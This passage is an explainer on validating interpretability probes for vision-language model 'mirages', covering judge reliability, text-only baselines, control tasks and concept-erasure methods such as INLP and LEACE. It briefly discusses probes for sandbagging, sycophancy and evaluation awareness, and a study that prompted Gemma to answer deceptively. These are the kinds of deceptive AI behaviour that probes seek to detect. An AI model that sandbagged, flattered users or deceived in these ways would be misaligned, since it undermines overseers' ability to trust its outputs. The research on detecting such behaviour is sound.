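3. If the image is a wrong one, is the response about what that image shows?
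4. Does the response describe the subject of the question as if it were visible?

A response to an invalid image is a mirage if the answer to the fourth question is yes, or if the answers to the second and third are both no.

To check the judge, two people labelled 420 responses without knowing its verdicts or which version of the model had written them, and a third person settled their 99 disagreements. The two could see the image, the question and the response, but still disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to wrong images from the same domain (about a third), 40 of 140 to wrong images from another domain, and 13 of 140 to blank images. People would probably agree more often on typical responses, because the sample deliberately included many on which two automatic judges had disagreed.

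When the results were reweighted to correct for the sampling, the judge caught 96% of the mirages that the human labellers had identified, but they had labelled only 60% of the responses it called mirages as such. It reported a mirage rate of 39%, against 25% for the human labellers. These figures imply that it misclassified about 20% of the non-mirages and 4% of the mirages, so its errors are not symmetric. They are not random either, because agreement was much better on blank images than on wrong ones. The judging prompt from Phantom-0, which includes only the response, had a precision of 48% when run with GPT-4o-mini.

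The researchers used the same four kinds of input to train models. They first adjusted the projector so that a question's representation was closer to that of its own image than to those of other images. They then fine-tuned the language model to answer when the image was valid and to decline otherwise. Across 15 training runs on ten base models, the share of invalid inputs that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs.

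| Image shown | Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, same domain | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Wrong, other domain | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Valid | Failure to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The mirage rate also fell on MMStar, a benchmark outside the training data, from 38% to 5% with almost no change in accuracy. The side effects varied a lot between runs. In one run on the model InternVL3-8B, failures to answer valid questions rose to 44% and accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

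The wrong images were essential to the result. When the researchers instead taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline unanswerable questions about valid images, the mirage rate on invalid images stayed at 77%. Wrong images chosen at random reduced mirages about as well as similar ones.

These results concern whether a model detects an invalid image, not whether it uses a valid one. The judge never labels a response to a valid image as a mirage, so the protocol provides no labels for the hidden case. A mirage on a wrong image also doesn't show that the model ignored the image. Any chest X-ray can answer the question "Is there evidence of pneumonia?", so a model could read another patient's X-ray correctly and have no evidence that it was the wrong one. The researchers audited their training pairs for wrong images that might show what the question asked about and found only 2 plausible cases in 3,000.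 However, the remaining mirages were most common on chest X-rays, where a wrong image is hardest to recognise.

A probe trained to tell valid inputs from invalid ones could also succeed without detecting anything about how the VLM uses the image. SigLIP, a separate model that scores how well an image matches a text, told the two kinds of input apart with an AUROC of 0.924 from the image and question alone. A high probe score on this label may therefore mean only that the VLM's activations encode whether the image and question match.

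### The picture, the caption and the answer

Text-only models have a similar labelling problem, but images make it harder because a label can refer to the picture's content, the caption's description of it, what the model detected in it or the model's output. When these match, as they often do, a probe trained on one may appear to detect another.

Zhou and colleagues used edited pictures to separate answers based on the picture from answers based on general knowledge. For example, they showed an ostrich with three legs and asked how many legs the animal had. The picture supports "three", while general knowledge suggests "two". Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of 197 normal pictures but for only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 cases, it repeated its original answer after the edit.

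They then trained small nonlinear probes to predict the count from the activation at the last token of the prompt. In 49.8% of the examples where the model gave the expected count, the probes assigned the true count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure was 62.5%. In later layers, the probes favoured the expected count. The edited ostrich would therefore be labelled "three" based on the picture and "two" based on the answer, and probes trained on these different labels would work best at different layers. If the pictures had all been normal, the labels would have been identical and nobody could have told which one a probe had learned.

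Captions can leave out details that a picture shows. The captions in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* have at most twelve words and name the type of image and its main subject, but no findings, so two X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, could have the same caption. When the researchers gave the judge the images instead of the captions, its verdict changed for 0.2% of blank images and 4.5% of wrong images from the same domain. This effect is small for judging whether an image is relevant, but it would be much larger for a label such as "the X-ray shows pneumonia", because the captions leave out that information.

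There is no direct label for what the model perceived. Zhou and colleagues infer it from a probe, but they trained that probe on correct counts. In the ostrich example, the model may have registered the count of three and then overrode it, or the count may be a trace in the activations that no later layer uses.

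## Training the probe and ruling out surface cues

A probe can predict mirage labels better than chance just by detecting how a response is worded. Ben-Levi and colleagues checked for this with matched pairs and a text-only classifier. The check is much more convincing on some benchmarks than on others.

### The mirage probes

The researchers tested Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B on VQA-RAD, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. After a model answered a question about an image, they fed the whole conversation, including the answer, through it again. At every layer, they recorded the residual stream, the MLP output, the attention output, and the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up the attention step).

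A response has many tokens and therefore many vectors at each layer. The researchers averaged them into one vector, either over the response text, over the image tokens and the response's closing marker, or over the image tokens and the response text together. Averaging over the response text generally worked best. They then trained four types of probe:

- a linear probe on the activations from one place in the model
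- a small two-layer neural network on the same activations, which can detect patterns that no single direction captures
- a linear probe on the activations of all layers, joined into one long vector
- a linear probe on the difference between the activations with the image and those without it

They trained each type of probe once on the contrastive pairs and once on a larger, unpaired set of labelled responses. They tested the pair-trained probes on up to 100 held-out responses from the larger set, half of them mirages.

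For comparison, they trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which receives only the words of a response. It lists the single words and two-word phrases g that occur in the response, computes

log p(y) + Σ log p(g|y)

for each label y, and picks the label with the higher total. The table shows accuracies for the residual stream, where chance is about 50%.

| Model, benchmark | Examples in pairs | Linear probe (pairs) | Naive Bayes (pairs) | Difference probe (pairs) | Linear probe (unpaired) | Naive Bayes (unpaired) |
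|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 98 | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% | 68.1% | 75.4% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 48 | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% | 73.1% | 81.1% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 18 | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 222 | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% | 61.4% | 77.1% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 314 | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% | 65.1% | 81.5% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 202 | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% | 63.2% | 79.6% |

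With paired training data, the linear probe beats Naive Bayes by 13 points on VQA-RAD for both models and by 1 to 12 points elsewhere. With unpaired data, Naive Bayes, which counts words, beats the probe by 7 to 16 points in every comparison. Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that the unpaired probes were probably picking up textual cues.

The phrase counts support this. In Ovis's unpaired VQA-RAD responses, expressions of uncertainty appeared 23 percentage points less often in mirages than in non-mirages. In Qwen's pairs, no group of phrases differed in frequency by more than 6 points, so pairing removed most of these cues. In Ovis's pairs, frequencies still differed by up to 17 points, though this is based on very few examples.

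The small neural network did no better than the linear probe on the pairs, which the researchers take as a sign that the model encodes mirages along a direction. But on Qwen's unpaired data, the network was 7 to 12 points better on the individual benchmarks. There may be too few pairs for a network to show an advantage.

In the paired data, the probe could not have found a mirage signal in the vision encoder or the projector. Both members of a pair share one image, so the encoder gives the same output for both, and the probe receives identical inputs with opposite labels. The unpaired data could have shown a signal there, for example if some types of image produced more mirages, but they showed none.

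### Small samples and the best of many scores

In Ben-Levi and colleagues' results, the pair-trained linear probe beats Naive Bayes for every combination of model, benchmark and activation type except Ovis's MLP outputs on MedXpertQA, where the probe scored 63.3% and Naive Bayes 66.7%. This contradicts their statement that the probe always wins, but neither score means much because the whole Ovis dataset for that benchmark has 33 examples.

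The unpaired scores are coarse because each test set had only about seven examples, a fifth of 33. The researchers used three random splits for the attention outputs, giving 21 test predictions. The best linear probe on Ovis's attention outputs scored 85.7% on MedXpertQA, or 18 out of 21. In the residual stream, with five splits, the score was 57.1%, or 20 out of 35.

The higher score, for attention, is also the best held-out accuracy across all heads and layers. A probe that guesses at random gets at least 18 of 21 predictions right about once in 1,300 attempts. If 500 such probes guess independently, the chance that at least one does this well is 31%.

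Larger test sets reduce this selection effect but don't remove it. If 1,000 probes that guess at random each classify 100 balanced examples, the best of them will typically score about 66%. Qwen's best pair-trained attention probes scored 81% on VQA-RAD, 64% on MMMU-Pro and 69% on MedXpertQA. Selection is unlikely to explain the 81%, but it could explain much of the 64%. The researchers averaged over several test samples, so chance would inflate their best scores less than in this example.

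The residual-stream scores also involve some selection. The researchers report whichever of the three averaging methods had the best held-out accuracy, and they do not state how they chose the layer. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) uses a similar procedure to predict whether medical VLMs will answer a question about a degraded image or reply "I don't know". It selects the layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC and reports that same AUROC. Picking among a few dozen layers inflates a score less than picking among hundreds of heads. Choosing the layer or head on validation data and using the test data only once avoids the problem in both cases.

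### The difference probe and the missing image

The difference probe scored highest, and Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest using it to classify mirages. But the label and half of the probe's input both come from the run without the image.

The recorded activations almost certainly cover the response text, including the response the model gave without the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, which applied the released code to another model, describes letting the model answer with and without the image, encoding both conversations and training on the difference. In a non-mirage, the response without the image by definition points out that the image is missing.

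In the pneumonia example, the difference for a non-mirage would be between "Yes, there is an opacity" and "I cannot see an image", while for a mirage it would be between two almost identical sentences. A probe could therefore recover the label from the refusal alone. Pairing does not help, because one member of each pair contains a refusal without the image and the other does not.

The regular expressions used for labelling would score 100% on this task, so the probe's score of 97% is unsurprising. The probe also has little practical use as a classifier, because anyone who can compute the difference already has both responses and can apply the labelling rule directly. Steering along the resulting direction might make the model say that images are missing without changing how it uses the images it has.

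One way to prevent the leak is to encode the same response twice, once with the image and once without it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* did this with the response the model gave to the image, and got an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.897 for the released code. A difference probe can therefore work without a second response. But the paper labelled examples by whether the image was valid, not whether the response was a mirage, so the result doesn't show that the probe would still detect mirages.

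### Two kinds of mirage, one direction or two

Ben-Levi and colleagues also use the probe scores to support their distinction between spurious-image and textual-bias mirages. They suggest that both arise because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, which teaches a model the easiest way to reach each one. They expect the two kinds to lie along different directions, which would make a mixture harder for one linear probe to detect.

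This would explain why probes trained on pairs did best on VQA-RAD, where GPT-5-mini's judgements of the questions suggest mostly spurious-image mirages. On the other two benchmarks, the same judgements suggest a mixture.

Mixing the two kinds could lower the probe's accuracy. Suppose they shift activations by the same distance s along perpendicular directions, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. With only one kind present, the best linear probe has an accuracy of Φ(s/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With an equal mixture, the best single direction lies halfway between the two shifts. Each shift has a component of only s/√2 along that direction, so the accuracy falls to Φ(s/(2√2)).

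For Qwen on VQA-RAD the accuracy was 72%, which corresponds to s ≈ 1.17. Mixing would lower accuracy to 66%. The actual scores on the other benchmarks were 58% and 57%, so under these assumptions mixing accounts for less than half of the drop. Answer format could contribute to the rest, since VQA-RAD has free-form and yes/no questions and the others are multiple-choice, which may affect both the labels and the wording of the responses.

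Another result counts against the hypothesis. The researchers trained one probe on questions that seemed answerable from the text and another on questions that seemed to need the image. If the two groups involved different directions, each probe should do worse on the other group's questions.

| Tested on | Trained on questions answerable from text | Trained on questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|
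| Questions answerable from text | 60.0% | 58.2% |
| Questions that need the image | 61.4% | 58.0% |

The probes transferred without loss. Ben-Levi and colleagues respond that whether a question seems to a human to need an image is different from what the model can infer from the text. This is plausible, but it makes the GPT-5-mini judgements weaker support for the hypothesis. The researchers say that validating the hypothesis will require steering, ablation or activation patching.

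They used the Naive Bayes comparison instead of causal validation, which they thought was impossible. According to the abstract, the comparison rules out surface lexical confounds. According to the limitations section, it rules out only one class of them, and this narrower claim fits the results better.

### Random labels

An older control tests how much a probe can achieve by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probes again to predict these tags. Since the random tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts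 of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the neural network memorises so well that its score is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than those on its second, but 5.4 points less selective, perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

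*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random tag never changes. The best strategy for the random task is to memorise the tag of every known word and guess the most frequent tag for the rest. The two accuracies therefore measure performance on different kinds of task.

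Newer versions of the control keep more of the original structure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state would lead to success. Success rates differed between positions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

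For mirage probes, the equivalent control would be to swap the two labels at random within each contrastive pair and repeat the whole experiment, including the search for the best head. Repeating this many times would show how high the best score gets when the labels carry no information. Ben-Levi and colleagues do not report this control.

However, a comparison with random labels can't reveal that a probe relies on a surface cue. The earlier probe that detects the words "this image" predicts the real labels well and fails on the shuffled ones, so its selectivity is high. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, but this holds only if nothing else in the input predicts the label.

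### How strong a text-only baseline should be

A text-only classifier can catch such cues if it is good enough, but naive Bayes is weak here because it treats phrases as independent evidence, ignores most word order, did not receive the question, and in one case had only 18 training responses. A result in the paper's appendix suggests that it missed some cues. When Ben-Levi and colleagues tested the classifier on VQA-RAD, it scored 73.6% after training on Ovis's MMMU-Pro pairs but 61.9% after training on VQA-RAD pairs. The activation probe trained on VQA-RAD pairs scored 75.0%.

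Hedging may be the reason, since hedges in the Ovis data were rarer in mirages than in non-mirages, both in the MMMU-Pro pairs and in the unpaired VQA-RAD responses. The other eleven transfers from pairs scored at most 54%, so this result may be partly luck. Still, the words of the responses were enough to score close to the probe on the benchmark where the probe's advantage had looked largest.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) used stronger baselines for probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate on the property each request was designed to test. Two text classifiers, one using word sequences and the other using sentence vectors from a separate model, E5, were each about 62% accurate. This gap is harder to attribute to wording, although a better text model might close part of it.

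For a VLM, the most demanding baseline is probably a second probe trained on the same model's activations without the image. An experimenter could feed in only the question and the response the model gave when it had the image, then train the second probe on these activations with the original labels. If this probe performed as well as the original, the label would be predictable from the text alone, and there would be no reason to think that the original probe had detected the model ignoring an image.

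### Removing the telling words

Experimenters can also delete the words that reveal a behaviour and test the probe on what remains. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* did this for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. System prompts and written reasoning often revealed the behaviour. Filtering out the revealing tokens lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

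The same study trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. Probes got an AUROC of 0.58 on the bias models, down from 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.51 on the sandbagging models, which is close to chance and down from 0.89. Mirage probes may also perform poorly, because a mirage with an image present is another behaviour that the model does not mention. However, the extra training may also have changed how the models represented the behaviour, so the lack of explicit mentions may not explain the whole drop.

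*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing highly predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A score that far below chance means the probes still separated the classes in the edited text but ranked them in reverse. The probes therefore depended heavily on keywords, although the activations may also have contained other information. The study also proposes training on malicious and harmless requests that share a vocabulary, which improved robustness in a small pilot.

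With mirages, an experimenter can keep the words of the response out of the probe's input by recording activations before the model starts writing. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) does this to estimate how confident a VLM should be in its answer. During training, its probe also receives activations from a blank image, and for correct answers it must give a higher score with the real image than with the blank one. After training, it needs only one pass over the prompt and the real image. The probe could still rely on the wording of the question, and it might meet the training condition partly by detecting blank images.

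### Format

A probe can separate classes by their format even when no particular word distinguishes them. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Because each type came from a single benchmark, another probe necessarily identified the source benchmark with 100% accuracy too.

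They then predicted each activation from its source, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction:

r = h − ĥ(source, options, length)

Probe accuracy on the remainder r fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. But this would have happened even if the model did represent the three types of reasoning differently. Subtracting what the source predicts makes the average activation almost the same for all three benchmarks, and therefore for all three types, so a linear probe cannot separate them. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal. They do show that the original 100% accuracy was not evidence of separate reasoning modes, because the effects of reasoning and format could not be separated in the data.

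Their steering test is also inconclusive. Steering towards another type of reasoning corrected 40% of wrong answers, compared with 32% for steering in random directions, but the test used at most 15 questions (p = 0.286).

A better design includes every class in every format. The contrastive pairs come close, since both members of a pair have the same source and answer format. Surface cues also confound probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, when test prompts look different from ordinary prompts.

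Experimenters can also train a probe on one format and test it on another. A failure is hard to interpret, because the model may represent the property differently in the new format. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, conclude that language models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. When a truth probe fails on unfamiliar phrasing, the cause may therefore be a limitation of the model as well as poor training of the probe. Ben-Levi and colleagues report how Naive Bayes transfers between benchmarks, but not how the activation probes do.

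### Same images, different text

In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) used a particularly clean control to test whether a VLM marks the objects in an image that matter for the current task. They put the text before the image so that the image tokens could depend on it, unlike in the mirage experiment.

The images showed three simple shapes. In one task, the prompt asked, for example, which shape was to the left of the green square. A linear probe took the image tokens of one shape and predicted whether that shape was the answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probe accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers.

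The researchers then trained new probes on the same images and labels, but replaced the task prompt with an empty one, a caption listing all the shapes, or a caption listing shapes that were not in the image. Accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. If the labels had been predictable from colour, shape or position, these probes would have succeeded too. The failures with captions also show that putting just any text about shapes before the image is not enough for a probe to succeed.

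Even with this control, the probe in the counting task might detect only a match between an object and a word, because a prompt such as "How many shapes are red?" names the colour of the relevant objects. The captions don't test for this, since they name all the shapes or none of them. The spatial task does, because its prompt names neither the correct shape nor the wrong one the probe has to distinguish from it.

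### Cause, consequence and use

None of these controls tests whether the labels are valid. If the mirage label partly tracks how predictable a question is, a probe that detects predictability can still outperform both a probe trained on random labels and a text classifier, and it can transfer between formats. Each control also rules out only the cues that somebody thought of or that the comparison classifier could find.

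The timing of the activations is a separate problem. Ben-Levi and colleagues averaged activations over the response, which usually includes the answer, so a direction found there may be a consequence of how the model answered. For example, after writing a confident "yes", the model may represent its confidence at all later tokens. Changing that representation could alter the rest of the explanation, but it would come too late to affect whether the model used the X-ray to reach its answer. Activations from the end of the prompt avoid this problem because the model has not yet started its answer.

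The model may not use a direction even if it precedes the answer and passes every control, as with the X-ray manufacturer in the earlier example. Song and colleagues distinguish between what their own probes can detect and what the model uses, even though the probes passed their control. They tested for use separately by adding the direction to an object's image tokens and checking whether the model's answer changed.

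## Erasing a direction to test whether the model needs it

To erase a direction, the experimenter removes its component from the activations during a run, lets the remaining layers work on the result, and checks whether the behaviour changes. If h is an activation and ŵ is the probe direction scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

The dot product h·ŵ measures how far h extends along the direction ŵ. Subtracting (h·ŵ)ŵ from h reduces this to zero and leaves the part of h at right angles to ŵ unchanged.

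If w = (1, 2) and h = (3, 1), the length of w is √5, so h·ŵ = 5/√5 = √5, and the part to subtract is √5·ŵ = (1, 2). Subtracting it leaves h′ = (2, −1). The weighted sum w·h′ is then 2 − 2 = 0. The sum is 0 for any activation after this subtraction, so the probe now gives the same output for every example.

### What one projection leaves behind

A different probe may still succeed after the erasure. In the two-coordinate example from Haufe and colleagues, projecting out the classifier's weights (1, 2) moves the class means from (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) to (1.2, −0.6) and (−1.2, 0.6), which leaves them separate.

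*Null It Out* (2020) deals with this by repeating the projection. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a classifier, projects out its direction, trains a new classifier on what remains, and continues until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. In the example, the second classifier would use the direction (2, −1). Removing that direction as well leaves every point at (0, 0), which erases the class information but also erases x₂, even though x₂ contained no class information.

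Projecting out a single direction can be enough to erase a concept if that direction is the difference between the class means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared one such projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. Both methods made gender about equally hard for a linear classifier to predict, but the single projection changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

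*LEACE* (2023) explains why this works. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean, if a convex loss such as cross-entropy measures the error. It then derives the smallest edit that makes the means equal, called least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). With two classes, the formula reduces to

r(h) = h − [ w·(h − μ) / (w·d) ] d

Here μ is the mean of all activations. As before, d is the difference of class means and w = Σ⁻¹d is the classifier direction. LEACE subtracts a multiple of d from each activation, and w determines the size of that multiple. In the example, LEACE replaces x₁ with −2x₂, the best linear estimate of the noise in x₁ given x₂, so the two coordinates keep their usual relationship and (3, 1) becomes (−2, 1).

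| Method | (3, 1) becomes | Class means afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out w | (2, −1) | Different | 0.53 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | Equal | 3.42 |
| Project out d | (0, 1) | Equal | 3.27 |
| LEACE | (−2, 1) | Equal | 2.67 |

LEACE also subtracts only the deviation from the mean, whereas plain projection sets the component along the direction to zero. This matters when zero is an unusual value. For example, if activations normally lie between 18 and 22 along the direction, zeroing shifts all of them by about 20, and the model may fail because it has never processed such activations. Subtracting the projection of h − μ instead of h avoids this.

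Making the class means equal does not remove all information about a concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept with two values, and that a linear score can still have an informative AUROC afterwards. Suppose that all non-mirages have the value 0 along some direction, while 90% of mirages have −1 and 10% have 9. Both means are 0, so LEACE changes nothing. But if lower values count as evidence of a mirage, the AUROC is 0.9. A later nonlinear layer could also use this difference.

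### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether a model needs the properties that probes can decode. They erased grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the experiment below, the word to predict was visible in the input, and BERT got 94% right before any erasure.

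| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
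| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the majority class, but erasing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was close to zero (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase results alone show that a property can be decodable at a given layer without being important for word prediction.

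The 87-point drop for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than it appears, because removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. INLP had removed the same number, leaving only 30 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the word hidden, INLP and random removal both lowered accuracy to 4.7%.

They also checked whether INLP had removed more than the intended property by giving BERT the correct labels as extra input and retraining the output layer. For coarse part of speech, word accuracy rose from 62% to 97%, which suggests that the missing labels accounted for the lost accuracy. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 74%, so the erasure had removed other useful information.

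A property can also matter more for some words than for others, which an average doesn't show. When the word was hidden from the model, erasing coarse part of speech cut accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners, such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed measuring the quality of an intervention before interpreting its effect on behaviour. Completeness is how fully it changes the targeted property, and selectivity is how far it leaves other properties unchanged. (The selectivity of probes under random labels is a different quantity.)

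Both require validation probes, which the experimenter trains on separate data from the probes that supply the intervention. The experimenter also balances these data so that the targeted property does not predict the others. Let P̂ be a validation probe's probabilities after the intervention and P\* the intended ones. The total variation distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For an intervention that rewrites a property to another value, completeness is

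C = 1 − δ(P̂, P\*)

where P\* puts all the probability on the new value. For erasure of a property with k values, it is

C = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] δ(P̂, P\*)

where P\* gives each value a probability of 1/k. The extra factor makes the worst possible score 0. Selectivity compares the probabilities for an untargeted property before (Q) and after (Q̂):

S = 1 − δ(Q̂, Q)/m, with m = max(1 − min Q, max Q)

The divisor m is the largest change that was possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

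R = 2CS/(C + S)

Suppose an experimenter erases a mirage direction and the validation probe's probability of a mirage falls from 0.95 to 0.60. That is 0.10 away from 0.50, so C = 1 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.80. If the probability that the question is about the chest moves from 0.7 to 0.6, then S = 1 − 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.86, and R ≈ 0.83. If the experimenter erased nothing, selectivity would be perfect (S = 1), but C would be only 0.10 and R about 0.18.

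Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". They hid the verb, and BERT had to choose between "lock" and "locks". The targeted property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), which determines the verb form. The untargeted property was the number of the nearby noun ("keys"), which doesn't affect the verb form. BERT chose the right form 98.6% of the time. The table shows the best setting of each method at the last layer.

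| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Rewrites, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient-based methods | Rewrite, nonlinear | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| INLP | Erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers. INLP removes the activation's components along the classifiers' directions, while AlterRep moves the activation to the other side of their decision boundaries, so that a singular subject is represented as plural. Erasure was the least reliable approach in nearly all earlier layers, where the gradient-based methods did best.

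Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is erasure itself. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives another valid sentence, but no English sentence has a subject without number. The validation probes were therefore never trained on activations with number erased, and their output on such activations may be arbitrary.

The definition of completeness makes this worse, because it requires the probe to split its probability evenly on every example. Suppose that erasure removes all information about number, and that the probe, given unfamiliar activations, assigns "singular" a probability of 0.99 on a random half of the examples and 0.01 on the rest. Its output is then useless for predicting number, but completeness is only 0.02. The completeness scores of INLP and RLACE may therefore understate how much information these methods removed. Training a new probe on the erased activations would settle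 this.

Rewriting also changed behaviour more consistently than erasure did, with AlterRep making BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time. Part of this difference is expected, because a model with no information about number would still choose the right verb about half the time. Rewriting has the same advantage for a mirage direction as for number, because models produce activations in which they used the image and activations in which they didn't, but perhaps none that match neither case.

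### A method without a probe

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same framework to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and to the much smaller Pythia-70M. Their method, hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), rewrites a property without training a probe to do it. It takes a word that expresses the new value, such as "are", and one that expresses the old value, such as "is", and computes the margin

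M = logit("are") − logit("is")

HDMI then changes the activation in small steps along the gradient of M. On subject-verb agreement, its reliability was 0.87 on Llama and 0.89 on Pythia, compared with 0.77 and 0.49 for AlterRep. On one Llama task about sentence structure, however, HDMI scored 0.63 and a gradient-based method scored 0.96. The comparison included no erasure methods, so it does not show whether erasure does better on newer models.

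HDMI is hard to apply to mirages because it needs words that express the property, and in the pneumonia example the model answers "yes" whether or not it used the X-ray. HDMI also changes the output by design, so a changed answer is not evidence that the model normally uses the property.

### Features the probe weights and features the model uses

Even when erasing a probe direction changes behaviour, the parts of it that matter to the probe may not be the parts that matter to the model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this by splitting activations into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network that approximates an activation as a sum

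h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a learned direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. The SAE in this study had 16,384 features, most of them inactive on any given input.

The researchers prompted Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False". A truth probe at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the features in two ways:

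- by |w·dᵢ|, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe direction
- by how strongly the difference between the logits of "True" and "False" responds to a small change in fᵢ

The two rankings had little in common. Their rank correlation was 0.10, and their top 100 lists shared only 12 features, though that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

Next, the researchers subtracted the contributions fᵢdᵢ of selected features while the model ran. Removing features that ranked high on both lists (shared features) flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and up to 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from garbled output. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers ranked the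 features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones.

A separate comparison used 16 features of each kind and also measured how far the probe's own score moved.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |
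| Strongest effect on the logits | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.399 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe moved its score over three times as far as removing the shared ones, but flipped half as many answers. This is because removing feature i lowers the probe's score by fᵢ(w·dᵢ), while its effect on the answer is roughly fᵢ times gᵢ, the sensitivity of the logits to that feature. The researchers chose these features for their large w·dᵢ, without considering gᵢ.

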